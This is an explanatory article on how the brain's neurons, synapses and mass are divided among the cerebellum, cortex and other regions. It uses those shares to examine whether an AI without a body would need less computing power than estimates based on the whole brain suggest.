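# How the brain's neurons and energy are divided between movement, sensation and thought, and what that implies for the computing power AI needs

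## Which parts of the brain are being compared, and why do their shares matter for AI?

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, and its nerve cells are spread unevenly through it. Most of its mass is in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the large upper part of the brain, and the wiring underneath. But most of its nerve cells are in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the skull that textbooks long described as an organ of movement. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what a person does. If a large part of the brain serves to move a body, those estimates may be too high for an AI program that has no body.

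### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the cells that carry most of the brain's signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that take in signals, and one long axon that carries the neuron's own signal away. That signal is a spike, a brief jump in the voltage across the cell's membrane. It starts when the voltage passes a threshold, then travels the length of the axon.

Synapses, where one neuron passes a signal to another, are near the axon's tips. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals into a narrow gap. The chemicals drift across and open channels in the next neuron's membrane, which pushes that neuron's voltage closer to its threshold or further from it. The size of the push is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and these changes are much of what neuroscientists mean by learning.

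This textbook picture leaves out a good deal. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists direct electrical contacts between cells and chemicals that spread to many nearby neurons, among other mechanisms. The brain also has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of these may take part in signalling. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote the study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. His best guess is that the extra mechanisms don't add much to the computing power needed to match the brain, though he stresses how little anyone knows about how the brain processes information.

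A brain region's share can be measured by its neurons, its synapses, the spikes that pass through those synapses, or its energy use. Its share can differ between these measures because they don't rise and fall in fixed proportion. For example, some kinds of neuron receive signals through many thousands of synapses and others through only a handful, so a region can have many neurons but relatively few synapses.

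### The parts of the brain

The cerebral cortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick that covers the two hemispheres of the large upper brain. It contains the cell bodies of its neurons and most of their synapses. The white matter beneath it is mostly axons running from one part of the brain to another. Anatomists often include this white matter when they publish a mass for "the cortex", so the cortex's reported share of brain mass often includes the mass of these axons.

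The cerebellum sits below the back of the cerebral hemispheres and has its own cortex, which is folded much more finely than the cerebral cortex. Nearly all of its neurons are granule cells, which are among the smallest neurons in the brain. Their signals converge on Purkinje cells, which are far larger and far fewer. The axons of the Purkinje cells carry the output of the cerebellar cortex to clusters of neurons deeper inside the cerebellum, which send signals to the brainstem and, through the thalamus, to the cerebral cortex. According to a university page, *The human cerebellum has much more surface area than a monkey’s "little brain"* (2020), the cerebellum takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume but contains more than half of its neurons, or about 80 percent by some estimates.

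Three other structures come up often:

- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and heartbeat, and most of the traffic between brain and body passes through it.
- The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped masses near the centre of the brain, passes signals from the senses, the cerebellum and elsewhere to the cerebral cortex.
- The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the hemispheres. They help to select and start actions, and they take part in learning from reward.

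These regions hold few neurons compared with the cerebral cortex or the cerebellum. But neuron count is a poor measure of their importance, since a small injury in the wrong part of the brainstem can stop a person's breathing.

Neuroscientists also divide the cerebral cortex by what each part does. Each area of sensory cortex mainly handles one sense: vision at the back of the head, hearing at the side, and touch in a strip that runs down from the crown. Motor cortex, just in front of the touch strip, mainly drives movement. The rest is association cortex, which combines information from several sources and is closely tied to language, planning and reasoning.

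Many anatomists reserve "sensory" for the first cortical area that a sense reaches and class the later areas for that sense as a kind of association cortex. Here, all cortex that mainly serves one sense counts as sensory. This is a choice of convention, and it moves a lot of tissue, especially the visual areas, from the association category to the sensory one.

### Why forecasters measure the brain in FLOP/s

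Computer speed is commonly measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions, multiplications and similar calculations a machine completes each second on numbers stored in something like scientific notation. The brain can be put on this scale by estimating the FLOP/s that would be enough to reproduce its performance, whether or not neurons do arithmetic. Because the brain is the one system known to perform every task that people perform, this estimate gives forecasters a target to compare with available hardware. Two early forecasters, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, asked when computers would reach such a target, though both recognised that the hardware would also need the right software. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who drew on his analysis for her own 2020 forecast, addressed part of the software problem by including the cost of training. Modern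 AI systems acquire their abilities through a long process of trial and error, which costs more for bigger systems. According to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra assumed that an AI able to transform the world would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for its less efficient design. She then estimated when somebody could afford to train one.

### The subtraction argument

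An estimate for the whole brain includes the circuits that keep a person upright and guide a hand to a cup. It is hard to see what use these are to cognitive work, meaning work whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer, such as programming, writing or analysis. That suggests taking them off the bill:

1. F FLOP/s is enough to match the whole human brain.
2. A fraction p of the brain's computation serves movement.
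3. That fraction can be removed without harming cognitive work.
4. So an AI limited to cognitive work needs only (1 − p)F.

This is the subtraction argument, where p is the movement share. If p were 0.8, an invented value, then 1 − p would be 0.2, and the AI would need a fifth of the computing power the whole brain needs.

Byrnes (2023) makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a machine with a human range of abilities). He treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what an AGI requires, and notes that some of it goes on processing an AGI could do without, such as smell. He guesses that savings of this kind come to "a factor of 2 or something". He discusses the cerebellum separately, and sees it as a workaround for how slowly signals travel along biological neurons. If he is right, fast chips might not need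 an equivalent, whether or not the machine has a body.

A fivefold saving would shrink Cotra's target from a system the size of ten human brains to one the size of two, but it would matter less for the date of her forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) judged that the forecast's central date, in the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible, mainly because algorithms had improved faster than Cotra expected. She had expected the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the figures Alexander cites put the real growth at 10.7-fold. If the computing power needed for training fell in proportion to p, a fivefold reduction would bring the forecast forward by about fifteen months at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one.

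The saving matters more for the cost of running an existing system, since the same hardware could run five copies instead of one. The amount of hardware an AGI needs also affects who can own one, which is a large part of why the subject interests Byrnes. Governments could more plausibly monitor an AGI that needs thousands of specialised chips than one that runs on a single gaming computer.

### What the premises commit one to

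F is enough, but nobody has shown that it is the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting the bricks in an existing one. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a more efficient design might use far fewer. The subtraction argument has the same limitation, so "needs only (1 − p)F" can mean only that (1 − p)F would be enough.

The bridge example also shows when a part's share can be subtracted from the total. Suppose 20,000 of the bricks are in the parapets. A builder who doesn't need parapets can manage with 80,000 bricks, provided the parapets hold nothing up. If the same bricks also stiffen the arch, the builder can't simply leave them out, even if the count is correct.

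Then there is the matter of what p is a fraction of. The argument requires a share of *computation*, which nobody can measure directly. What anatomists can supply is a share of neurons, synapses, mass or energy, and any of these can stand in for computation only on further assumptions. Carlsmith's preferred method shows where the assumptions enter. Its largest ingredients, leaving learning aside, are a cost for each spike that arrives at a synapse and a cost for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire. In symbols, a region with N neurons and S synapses, where each synapse receives r spikes a second, adds roughly

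*a* × S × r + *b* × N

to the total. Here *a* is the number of operations per arriving spike and *b* is the number of operations per second for each neuron. Add this up over all regions and the result is F; add it up over the movement regions alone, divide by F, and the result is p.

p will be close to the movement regions' share of neurons if *b* is large, and close to their share of synapses, weighted by how active those synapses are, if the synapse term dominates. So two people could agree on the anatomy and still disagree about p. The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that *a* and *b* are the same everywhere, which may well be false.

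The choice of resource can greatly change the estimate. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his own report, describes scaling up from the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye, to the whole brain. The multiplier ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. The retina is an extreme case. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and adds that its share might be larger by any of the other measures.

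Besides FLOP/s, a computer needs memory and the capacity to move data quickly to where the next operation happens. Carlsmith assumes both are available in adequate amounts. A movement share of FLOP/s may not apply to memory, so the saving on a real machine could be larger or smaller than (1 − p) suggests.

Even once the resource is chosen, someone has to decide where the movement circuits end. Neurons in the motor cortex that send their axons down to the spinal cord clearly belong on the movement side. Further inward are areas involved in preparing a movement, then in choosing between possible movements, and then in weighing goals, with no obvious place to draw the line. One could even say that the whole brain serves movement, because a person can only communicate a thought by speaking, writing or otherwise moving. On that reading p is close to 1 and the argument fails, because it would remove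 the circuits for thinking along with those for movement.

Labels on a map of the brain don't settle which parts serve movement, sensation or thought. Carlsmith notes that the visual cortex takes part in motor processing, and that neuroscientists have become less inclined to see each cortical region as highly specialised for one job. Outside the outermost sensory and motor systems, nobody knows what task most neural circuits perform. Of the regions that are hard to classify, the cerebellum has the most neurons. The first brain-imaging studies of human cognition found activity there that the demands of movement could not explain, according to a review by Buckner reprinted in *The ‘Little Brain’, often forgotten*.

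"Removed without harming cognitive work" can also mean either that an adult who lost the circuit could still write the report or debug the program, or that a system that never had the circuit could have learned to do so. An adult could manage without a circuit that was needed for learning, if a child has to reach for things and handle them to form the concepts that the adult later uses sitting still. Neither meaning quite fits an AI that learns from text and images, because its starting point differs from both an adult's and a child's.

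## How many neurons does each part of the brain hold?

Neurons are easier to count than synapses or spikes, but nobody measured their number in a whole human brain until 2009. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled on 100 billion around 1991, though no clear study supported that figure. Textbooks also often said that the brain had a trillion glial cells, its main non-neuronal cells. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting and put the number of glial cells below 100 billion.

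### Counting in slices and counting in soup

The older way to count brain cells is stereology. An anatomist cuts thin slices of tissue, counts the cells inside small three-dimensional sampling boxes under a microscope, and scales up to the full volume. This works where cells are spread fairly evenly. But neuron density varies greatly between brain structures and also varies within them, which makes stereology impractical for a whole brain, as Darwinian Conservatism's *The Very Rough Estimate of 86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain* (2026) explains. Anatomists mostly used it on one structure at a time, so anyone who wanted a total had to add up results from different laboratories and brains.

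The isotropic fractionator eliminates the unevenness. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, neuroscientists in Rio de Janeiro, published the method in 2005. In 2009, they applied it to human brains with Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*.

The team pumped preservative through the brain's arteries, then soaked the brain in it for another day and a half. The preservative had to make the nuclei firm enough to survive grinding, but more than 48 hours of preservation would have spoiled a stain needed later. The researchers then cut the brain into three parts: the cerebellum, the cerebral cortex with its white matter, and a remainder that included the basal ganglia, the thalamus and most of the brainstem.

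The researchers ground up each part in a detergent solution that breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. A cell normally has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the number of cells. They shook the liquid hard to spread the nuclei evenly, so that any small sample would be much the same as any other. Then they added a dye that makes DNA glow, counted the nuclei in a small measured volume under a microscope, and scaled the count up to the full volume.

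That gives the number of cells of all kinds. To pick out the neurons, they took a sample of the liquid and added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron but not of glial cells. They looked at 500 or more nuclei in each sample and noted what fraction carried the antibody. The whole calculation is then

neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × fraction with NeuN

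The cerebellum held about 85 billion cells on average. Roughly 81 percent of their nuclei contained NeuN, a protein that marks neurons, which gives about 69 billion neurons. Processing one brain took four to six weeks.

The drawback is that once the tissue is ground up, nobody can tell where in the piece a given neuron was, so the method can't give separate counts for areas of the cortex smaller than the pieces cut beforehand. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, a review from the stereologists' side, points out that stereology has the advantage of keeping the regions intact. It also accepts that the fractionator can give reliable totals, provided the stain identifies the cells correctly.

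### The 2009 count

Azevedo and colleagues counted the cells in the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of non-neurological causes and had shown no cognitive impairment. The brains held 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons on average, where the second number is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual brains typically lie from the average. The neurons and the mass were divided very differently:

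| Part of the brain | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% |
| Cerebral cortex with white matter | 1,233 g | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% |
| Remainder | 118 g | 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% |

By these figures, a gram of cerebellum has about 450 million neurons and a gram of cortex about 13 million. The cortex's figure is low partly because about half of its listed mass is white matter. Its grey matter alone makes up 42 percent of the brain's mass and has about 26 million neurons per gram. The cerebellum still has about 17 times as many neurons per gram, because its granule cells are so small.

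The result of the subtraction argument depends heavily on which of the two share columns it uses. If we assign the whole cerebellum, and no other part of the brain, to movement, the movement share is 0.8 by neuron count and 0.1 by mass, an eightfold difference. An AI without a body would then need a fifth of the whole brain's computing power by the first measure and nine tenths by the second. Both results use data from the same four brains and the same doubtful assumption about what the cerebellum does.

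The count omits the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut through it at inconsistent levels. It also misclassifies several kinds of neuron as nonneuronal because the NeuN antibody doesn't mark them. These include Purkinje cells, which are too few to change the total noticeably but carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, so a cell count reveals little about what cells do.

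Some neurons in the brainstem also go unmarked, so the count of 0.7 billion for the remainder is too low. But the remainder contains only about 8.4 billion cells of any kind, and they can't all be neurons because much of that tissue is axon bundles. Even if they were, the brain's total would rise to about 94 billion neurons, and the cerebellum would still have 74 percent of them.

### How far to trust "86 billion"

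Earlier stereological counts vary considerably. For the cerebellum, Azevedo and colleagues cite 70 billion neurons from Lange in 1975 and 101 billion from Andersen's group in 1992. For the cortex, they cite several results, the most recent being Pelvig's 21 to 26 billion in 2008. From such studies, they infer that the whole brain could have anywhere from 75 to 125 billion neurons, a range that includes their own figure.

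The number of neurons in the cortex has become less certain since the 2009 study, which found an average of 16.3 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists two stereological studies of about a hundred brains each, with averages of 16.5 and 21 billion. It also lists a 2023 study by Castro-Fonseca's group, which used the fractionator on 43 brains and found an average of 10.2 billion and a range of 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Even the highest of those 43 counts is below the 2009 average, although both teams used the same method. Within each of these three larger studies, the cortex with the most neurons had at least twice as many as the one with the fewest.

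Goriely's objection is to the total, and it is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The 2009 paper doesn't list the four totals, but it gives the lowest (78.82 billion), the highest (95.40 billion), the average and the standard deviation. That leaves two unknown values and two equations, so he could work out the missing pair: 79.72 and 90.30 billion. He then asked how well four such values pin down the average for men in general. If neuron numbers follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval is

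average ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of brains and *t* is a multiplier that grows as samples shrink. For four brains *t* is 3.182. The margin is therefore 3.182 × 8.1 / 2, or about 13 billion, and the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion.

We should expect a wide interval from four brains. The harder problem for the 86 billion figure is that the only other whole-brain count Goriely could find was lower. Lent's group published that count in 2013. They used the fractionator on five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment and got an average of 67.3 billion neurons. The highest count among the women, 72.1 billion, is below the lowest among the four men.

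Goriely considers possible reasons for the difference but can't confirm any. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against the men's 1,509. Scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion gives 78.6 billion, much closer to the men's. But among the women, heavier brains didn't have more neurons. The second heaviest brain had the fewest, and the second lightest had the most. Age is another possible reason, but researchers now think the cortex loses very few neurons in healthy ageing.

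Accounts of the cortical studies conflict on whether men and women have different numbers of neurons. Pittella reports no difference, but ISSIA's *In memoriam Professor DMSc Bente Pakkenberg*, a stereology society's tribute to the researcher behind one of those studies, gives her averages as 23 billion for men and 19 billion for women. Even a gap of 4 billion would account for only about a fifth of the 19 billion difference between the two whole-brain studies. One or both teams may also have made an unnoticed error in dissecting or processing the tissue, but nine brains are too few to tell.

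Two scientists involved in this research replied in 2025. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the estimate and stresses the difficulty of doing this research on human brains after death, though he too recommends using such numbers cautiously. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism, Christopher von Bartheld replied that biological variation means no single number could be right for eight billion people, but that a rough estimate and a range are still worth having. The blog averages all nine brains and gets 76 billion.

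The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and the dispute barely affects estimates of how neurons are divided between structures. An error that inflates every count by the same proportion, such as a mistake in measuring the liquid, cancels out when one count is divided by another. Only an error confined to one structure can shift the shares. The pairing that gives the cerebellum the smallest share, Lange's low cerebellar count and the top of Pelvig's cortical range, puts it at about 72 percent of the brain's neurons. Andersen's high count and the 2023 cortical average put it at about 90 percent. The 80 percent figure is therefore accurate to within about ten points. It is much more certain that the cerebellum holds a majority. If it has 69 billion neurons, the cortex would need about 68 billion for the rest of the brain to match it, and the highest count for any single person in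 Pittella's table is 32 billion.

### Four to one, in most mammals

Humans are typical of mammals in having about four fifths of their neurons in the cerebellum. They have 4.2 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* fits a straight line through counts from four groups of mammals, including rodents and primates. The line has a slope of 4.16, which means that a species with one more neuron in its cortex tends to have about four more in its cerebellum. The analysis did not cover elephants, although they are afrotherians.

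The rest of the brain has not gained neurons as fast as the cortex and cerebellum. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares 41 species and proposes that early mammals had roughly two cortical and eight cerebellar neurons for every neuron elsewhere in the brain. The 2009 figures for humans are about 24 and 100. By these estimates, the number of neurons in the cortex and the number in the cerebellum have each grown about twelvefold relative to the rest of the brain. We would expect them to grow together if the two structures work as a pair, and Herculano-Houzel's group interprets the pattern that way. The evidence is indirect, though, since they could also grow together because the same developmental processes control both.

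Species vary a fair amount around the typical ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons. Among carnivores, *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports ratios of 3.2 for the dog, 3.8 for the cat and 7.4 for the lion. The brown bear's ratio is far higher, at 36.9. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the cerebellum has unusually many neurons. The paper describes the lion's cortex as having fewer neurons than would be predicted from its cerebellum.

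### The elephant

The African elephant is a more extreme case. For *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cut the right half of one adult male's brain into 381 pieces, counted the neurons with the fractionator and doubled the result. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and had 257 billion neurons, three times the usual human figure. Of these, 251 billion (97.5 percent) were in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, although it had more than twice the mass of a human cortex. There were about 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical neuron.

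The elephant figure comes from only one animal. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* suggests that individuals of the same species differ by roughly 20 to 50 percent, and a correction of that size would not bring the elephant's ratio close to four to one.

The elephant paper suggests that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons help control its trunk. A trunk has no bones or joints, so it can bend in any direction at any point along its length, and its tip is extremely sensitive to touch. Controlling it might take an enormous amount of sensory and motor processing. The paper also considers infrasound, the very low calls that elephants use to communicate, but judges it a less likely explanation. Bats that navigate by echo also have a relatively large cerebellum, but that turned out to be because their cortex is small. The trunk explanation is explicitly speculative,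 and nobody has traced the extra neurons to trunk control. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that the human cerebellum is mainly for movement, because humans, at 4.2 to one, don't have the elephant's surplus.

The total number of neurons can't determine intelligence, because elephants would then be far more intelligent than people. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum tracks cognitive ability best, but this also fails, since elephants have about 256 billion neurons there and humans have 85 billion. The elephant paper instead favours counting only neurons in the cortex, which puts humans (16 billion) above gorillas and orang-utans (an estimated 9 billion), chimpanzees (8 billion), elephants (5.6 billion), and macaques and baboons (1 to 3 billion). This order is plausible, and elephants do share some abilities with great apes, such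 as recognising themselves in a mirror. But the researchers narrowed the hypothesis to the cortex after they had the elephant's numbers, so the elephant isn't an independent test of it.

Other evidence for a link between neuron numbers and ability is mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, part of a dispute about the intelligence of extinct animals, looks at differences within species. If the number of neurons itself matters, individuals with more of them should also perform better. Guppies bred for larger brains fit this prediction, but laboratory mice do not. In humans, where neuron number can only be estimated indirectly, the effect is moderate and differs markedly between the sexes.

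## Why does the cerebellum have so many neurons, and how much does each contribute?

Nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which occupy the same position in a circuit that repeats, with small variations, across the cerebellar cortex. How much each granule cell can contribute depends on the inputs it receives and where it sends its output.

### From mossy fibres to the deep nuclei

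Signals enter the cerebellum mainly along axons called mossy fibres, which carry information from the senses, copies of movement commands, and signals relayed from the cerebral cortex. Each mossy fibre swells at intervals into knobs called rosettes, which granule cells grip with the claw-like ends of their dendrites. Each dendrite grips one rosette, so a granule cell has about as many inputs as dendrites, usually four but ranging from two to seven. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, measured a patch of rat cerebellum and found about three granule cells for every rosette. With four dendrites per cell, each rosette feeds about a dozen granule cells.

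A granule cell typically fires when three of its four inputs are active. Its axon carries the spike towards the surface of the cerebellum, then splits like a T into two branches, called parallel fibres, that run in opposite directions. In rhesus monkeys, these fibres average 6.6 millimetres in length, according to *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, a review by Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025).

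Purkinje cells spread their dendrites in flat fans at right angles to the parallel fibres, so one fibre passes through the fans of many Purkinje cells. The fibre connects with only about half of them, usually through a single synapse each. Each Purkinje cell combines the signals it receives, and its axon inhibits neurons in the deep nuclei, the clusters that pass on the cerebellum's output. These neurons can therefore fire more when Purkinje cells fire less.

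A Purkinje cell also receives input from a climbing fibre, which comes from a part of the brainstem called the inferior olive, winds around the cell's thick dendrites and excites it powerfully. In the standard account, a spike on the climbing fibre signals an error and changes the weights of the parallel-fibre synapses that were active at about the same time, so the Purkinje cell responds differently when a similar pattern comes back.

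Some adult human Purkinje cells may have more than one climbing fibre, rather than the single fibre described in textbooks. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, examined 44 human Purkinje cells with labelled climbing fibres. Five clearly had more than one, and up to half may have. Different parts of such a cell could receive different teaching signals.

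### The Marr–Albus theory

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the cerebellum has so many granule cells because they recode the mossy-fibre input in a way that helps Purkinje cells tell similar patterns apart. Each granule cell responds to a combination of inputs, and two patterns that share most of their active fibres share a smaller fraction of their combinations. Marr thought the teaching signal strengthened the active synapses, while Albus thought it weakened them, and later experiments found mostly weakening.

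A small invented network shows the effect. Take eight mossy fibres, numbered 1 to 8, and one granule cell for every possible set of four fibres, which makes 70 granule cells. Each fires if at least three of its four inputs are active. Now compare two patterns:

- Pattern A activates fibres 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Pattern B activates fibres 1, 2, 3 and 5.

The patterns share three of their four active fibres, an overlap of 75 percent. Pattern A makes 17 granule cells fire: the one wired to exactly those four fibres, and 16 wired to three of them plus one other. Pattern B also makes 17 fire, but only eight cells fire for both, so the overlap drops to 47 percent. The activity also becomes sparser, since each pattern activates half of the mossy fibres but only about a quarter of the granule cells.

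The recoding also makes new tasks possible. Suppose a Purkinje cell should respond to 1-2-3-4 and to 5-6-7-8, but not to 1-2-5-6 or 3-4-7-8. If the eight fibres connected to it directly, its input would be the sum of the active fibres' weights. The two patterns it should respond to use each fibre exactly once between them, and so do the two it should ignore, so both pairs have the same combined input whatever the weights are. No set of weights can therefore put both patterns in the first pair above a threshold and both in the second pair below it.

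With the granule cells in between, the task is easy. The cell wired to fibres 1, 2, 3 and 4 fires only for the first pattern, because each of the other three activates at most two of its inputs. Likewise, the cell wired to fibres 5, 6, 7 and 8 fires only for the second. The Purkinje cell only needs to give those two granule cells a large weight and the rest a small one.

Representing combinations of inputs takes a lot of neurons. According to figures from the 1960s, about 7,000 mossy fibres in the cat feed the roughly 200,000 granule cells that connect to one Purkinje cell. Covering every possible set of four fibres would take about 100 trillion granule cells, one per set, so the cerebellum has only a tiny sample of the combinations. Adding granule cells enlarges the sample, and each one is small and has few connections to maintain.

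Billings and colleagues varied the number of inputs per granule cell in a model of a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, with 176 rosettes and 509 granule cells. More inputs generally made the activity sparser, as long as about three quarters of a cell's inputs had to be active for it to fire. However, with many inputs, so few cells fired at low and moderate levels of mossy-fibre activity that different patterns became indistinguishable. Networks with few inputs per cell kept the patterns distinct over the widest range of activity while still making them sparser. Billings and colleagues suggest that this is why granule cells have had about four dendrites ever since fish appeared.

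### How many granule cells fire at once?

Marr and Albus assumed that only a small fraction of granule cells are active at any time. The wiring alone doesn't guarantee this. If mossy fibres are active independently of one another, the chance that at least three of a granule cell's four inputs are active together is about 8 percent when each fibre is active 30 percent of the time, and 82 percent when each is active 80 percent of the time. Nearby Golgi cells can inhibit the granule cells, but experiments have to show how much they do so in a moving animal.

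Experimenters had trouble recording from many granule cells at once until they could use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active cell. In 2017 several groups using this method, including those of Laura Knogler, Mark Wagner and Andrea Giovannucci, reported dense activity in zebrafish larvae and mice, with many granule cells responding during sensory stimulation or movement tasks. A calcium signal outlasts the spikes that cause it, so cells that fired at slightly different moments can appear to be active together. Even so, the results were hard to reconcile with a code in which only a few percent of cells take part.

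Later theory suggests that the original assumption came from the choice of task. Modellers had usually tested granule-cell networks on sorting random patterns into categories, such as "good" and "bad". The networks do this best with fewer than 10 percent of their cells active, however many patterns they have to learn. In limb control, the right output changes smoothly with the limb's position and speed, and the models performed best on such slowly varying outputs when a much larger fraction of cells was active.

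The reason is the same overlap that the Marr–Albus theory sets out to reduce. When two patterns activate separate sets of granule cells, learning about one doesn't affect the response to the other. This helps if the patterns belong to unrelated categories. But if they represent an arm at 30 degrees and the same arm at 31 degrees, the right response to one is nearly right for the other, and a network with overlapping activity has to learn little more to get the second. In a similar circuit that processes smells in the insect brain, only 5 to 10 percent of the cells respond to a given odour. That fits the theory, since recognising an odour is more like sorting patterns into categories than controlling a movement.

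In these models, a small number of inputs per granule cell still worked best for every task they covered. So there is still a case for having a great many small neurons, even if there is no longer one for keeping most of them silent. That case applies to learning in general and doesn't show what the cerebellum is for. The network in the example would work equally well whether its eight fibres carried joint angles or anything else.

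Granule cells may also be numerous because they divide up signals by speed. Mossy fibres carry anything from slow changes in firing to bursts of about a thousand spikes a second. For *Gradients in the mammalian cerebellar cortex enable Fourier-like transformation*, Straub, Witter and colleagues (2020) recorded from granule cells in slices of mouse cerebellum. They found that cells near the white matter needed about 45 percent more current to fire than cells near the Purkinje layer, and responded better to fast input, while the shallower cells responded better to slow input. In a simulation, this variety reduced the number of granule cells needed to learn a sequence of firing rates, so if the same holds in the living brain, a uniform population would have to be even larger to do the same work.

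### Recounting the cerebellum by synapses

Counting synapses instead of neurons gives a very different picture of the cerebellum. To avoid counting any synapse twice, we can assign each one to the cell that receives the signal:

cerebellar synapses ≈ granule cells × inputs per granule cell + Purkinje cells × inputs per Purkinje cell

If all 69 billion cerebellar neurons were granule cells with four inputs each, they would have 276 billion input synapses.

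For the second term we need the number of Purkinje cells. *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions*, which compared people with and without autism, found an average of 16 million in one half of the cerebellum in those without autism, which implies about 32 million in all. A less direct estimate uses the ratio of about 2,700 granule cells to each Purkinje cell in the eleventh month of life, cited in *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum* (Fichtl, Büttner and colleagues, 2018). If the ratio holds in adults, 69 billion granule cells would go with about 26 million Purkinje cells. The 2025 review gives Purkinje cells as about 0.5 percent of cerebellar neurons, which would be 345 million, more than ten times what either of the human counts supports. About 30 million is a reasonable figure to use.

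The number of inputs per Purkinje cell is much less certain. Most parallel fibres connect to a Purkinje cell on spines, tiny protrusions that cover its thinner dendrites. Researchers estimate the number of spines by multiplying total dendrite length by the number of spines per micrometre, and recent studies disagree about both.

Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024), in *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, filled six human Purkinje cells with dye and traced them. Each cell's dendrites averaged about 2 centimetres in total length, with 2 spines per micrometre. The cells had 38,000 spines on average, though the largest had 98,000. Busch and Hansel stained five human Purkinje cells with an antibody and measured 6.4 centimetres of dendrite per cell and 6.8 spines per micrometre, from which they estimated 400,000 to 600,000 spines. By their measurements,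 the Purkinje cell has the largest dendrites of any recorded human neuron, eleven times as long as those of a mouse Purkinje cell.

Busch and Hansel also argue that some spines carry more than one synapse. About 7 percent are branched and can hold two. Another 10 percent or so are clusters, which may hold more than four and which they hadn't found reported before. Half a million spines could then carry about 750,000 synapses, and their upper estimate is a million. Nobody yet knows whether each swelling on a cluster is a working synapse.

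The lowest of these estimates is probably an undercount. The 2024 study by Masoli and colleagues also reported about 5,000 spines per cell in mice, whereas newer mouse work, some of it using electron microscopes, suggests 30,000 to 40,000. If the human figure is too low by the same factor of about seven, the corrected value is roughly 270,000. The 2025 review, which has the same lead author as the 2024 study, gives about 360,000 for humans.

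Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the human neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex, has about 150 trillion synapses. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex. By the 2009 cell count, cortical grey matter weighs about 630 grams, which is roughly 600,000 cubic millimetres. Multiplying that density by that volume gives a higher total, about 400 trillion synapses. The table combines both cortical totals with a low, a middle and a high figure for the Purkinje cell.

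| Synapses per Purkinje cell | Total in cerebellum | Cerebellar share if cortex has 150 trillion | Cerebellar share if cortex has 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 1.4 trillion | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 360,000 | 11 trillion | 7% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 trillion | 17% | 7% |

The cerebellum therefore has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but somewhere between 0.4 and 17 percent of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum together. Leaving out the lowest Purkinje figure, for the reason above, narrows the range to between 3 and 17 percent. That range is much closer to the cerebellum's 10 percent share of brain mass than to its share of neurons.

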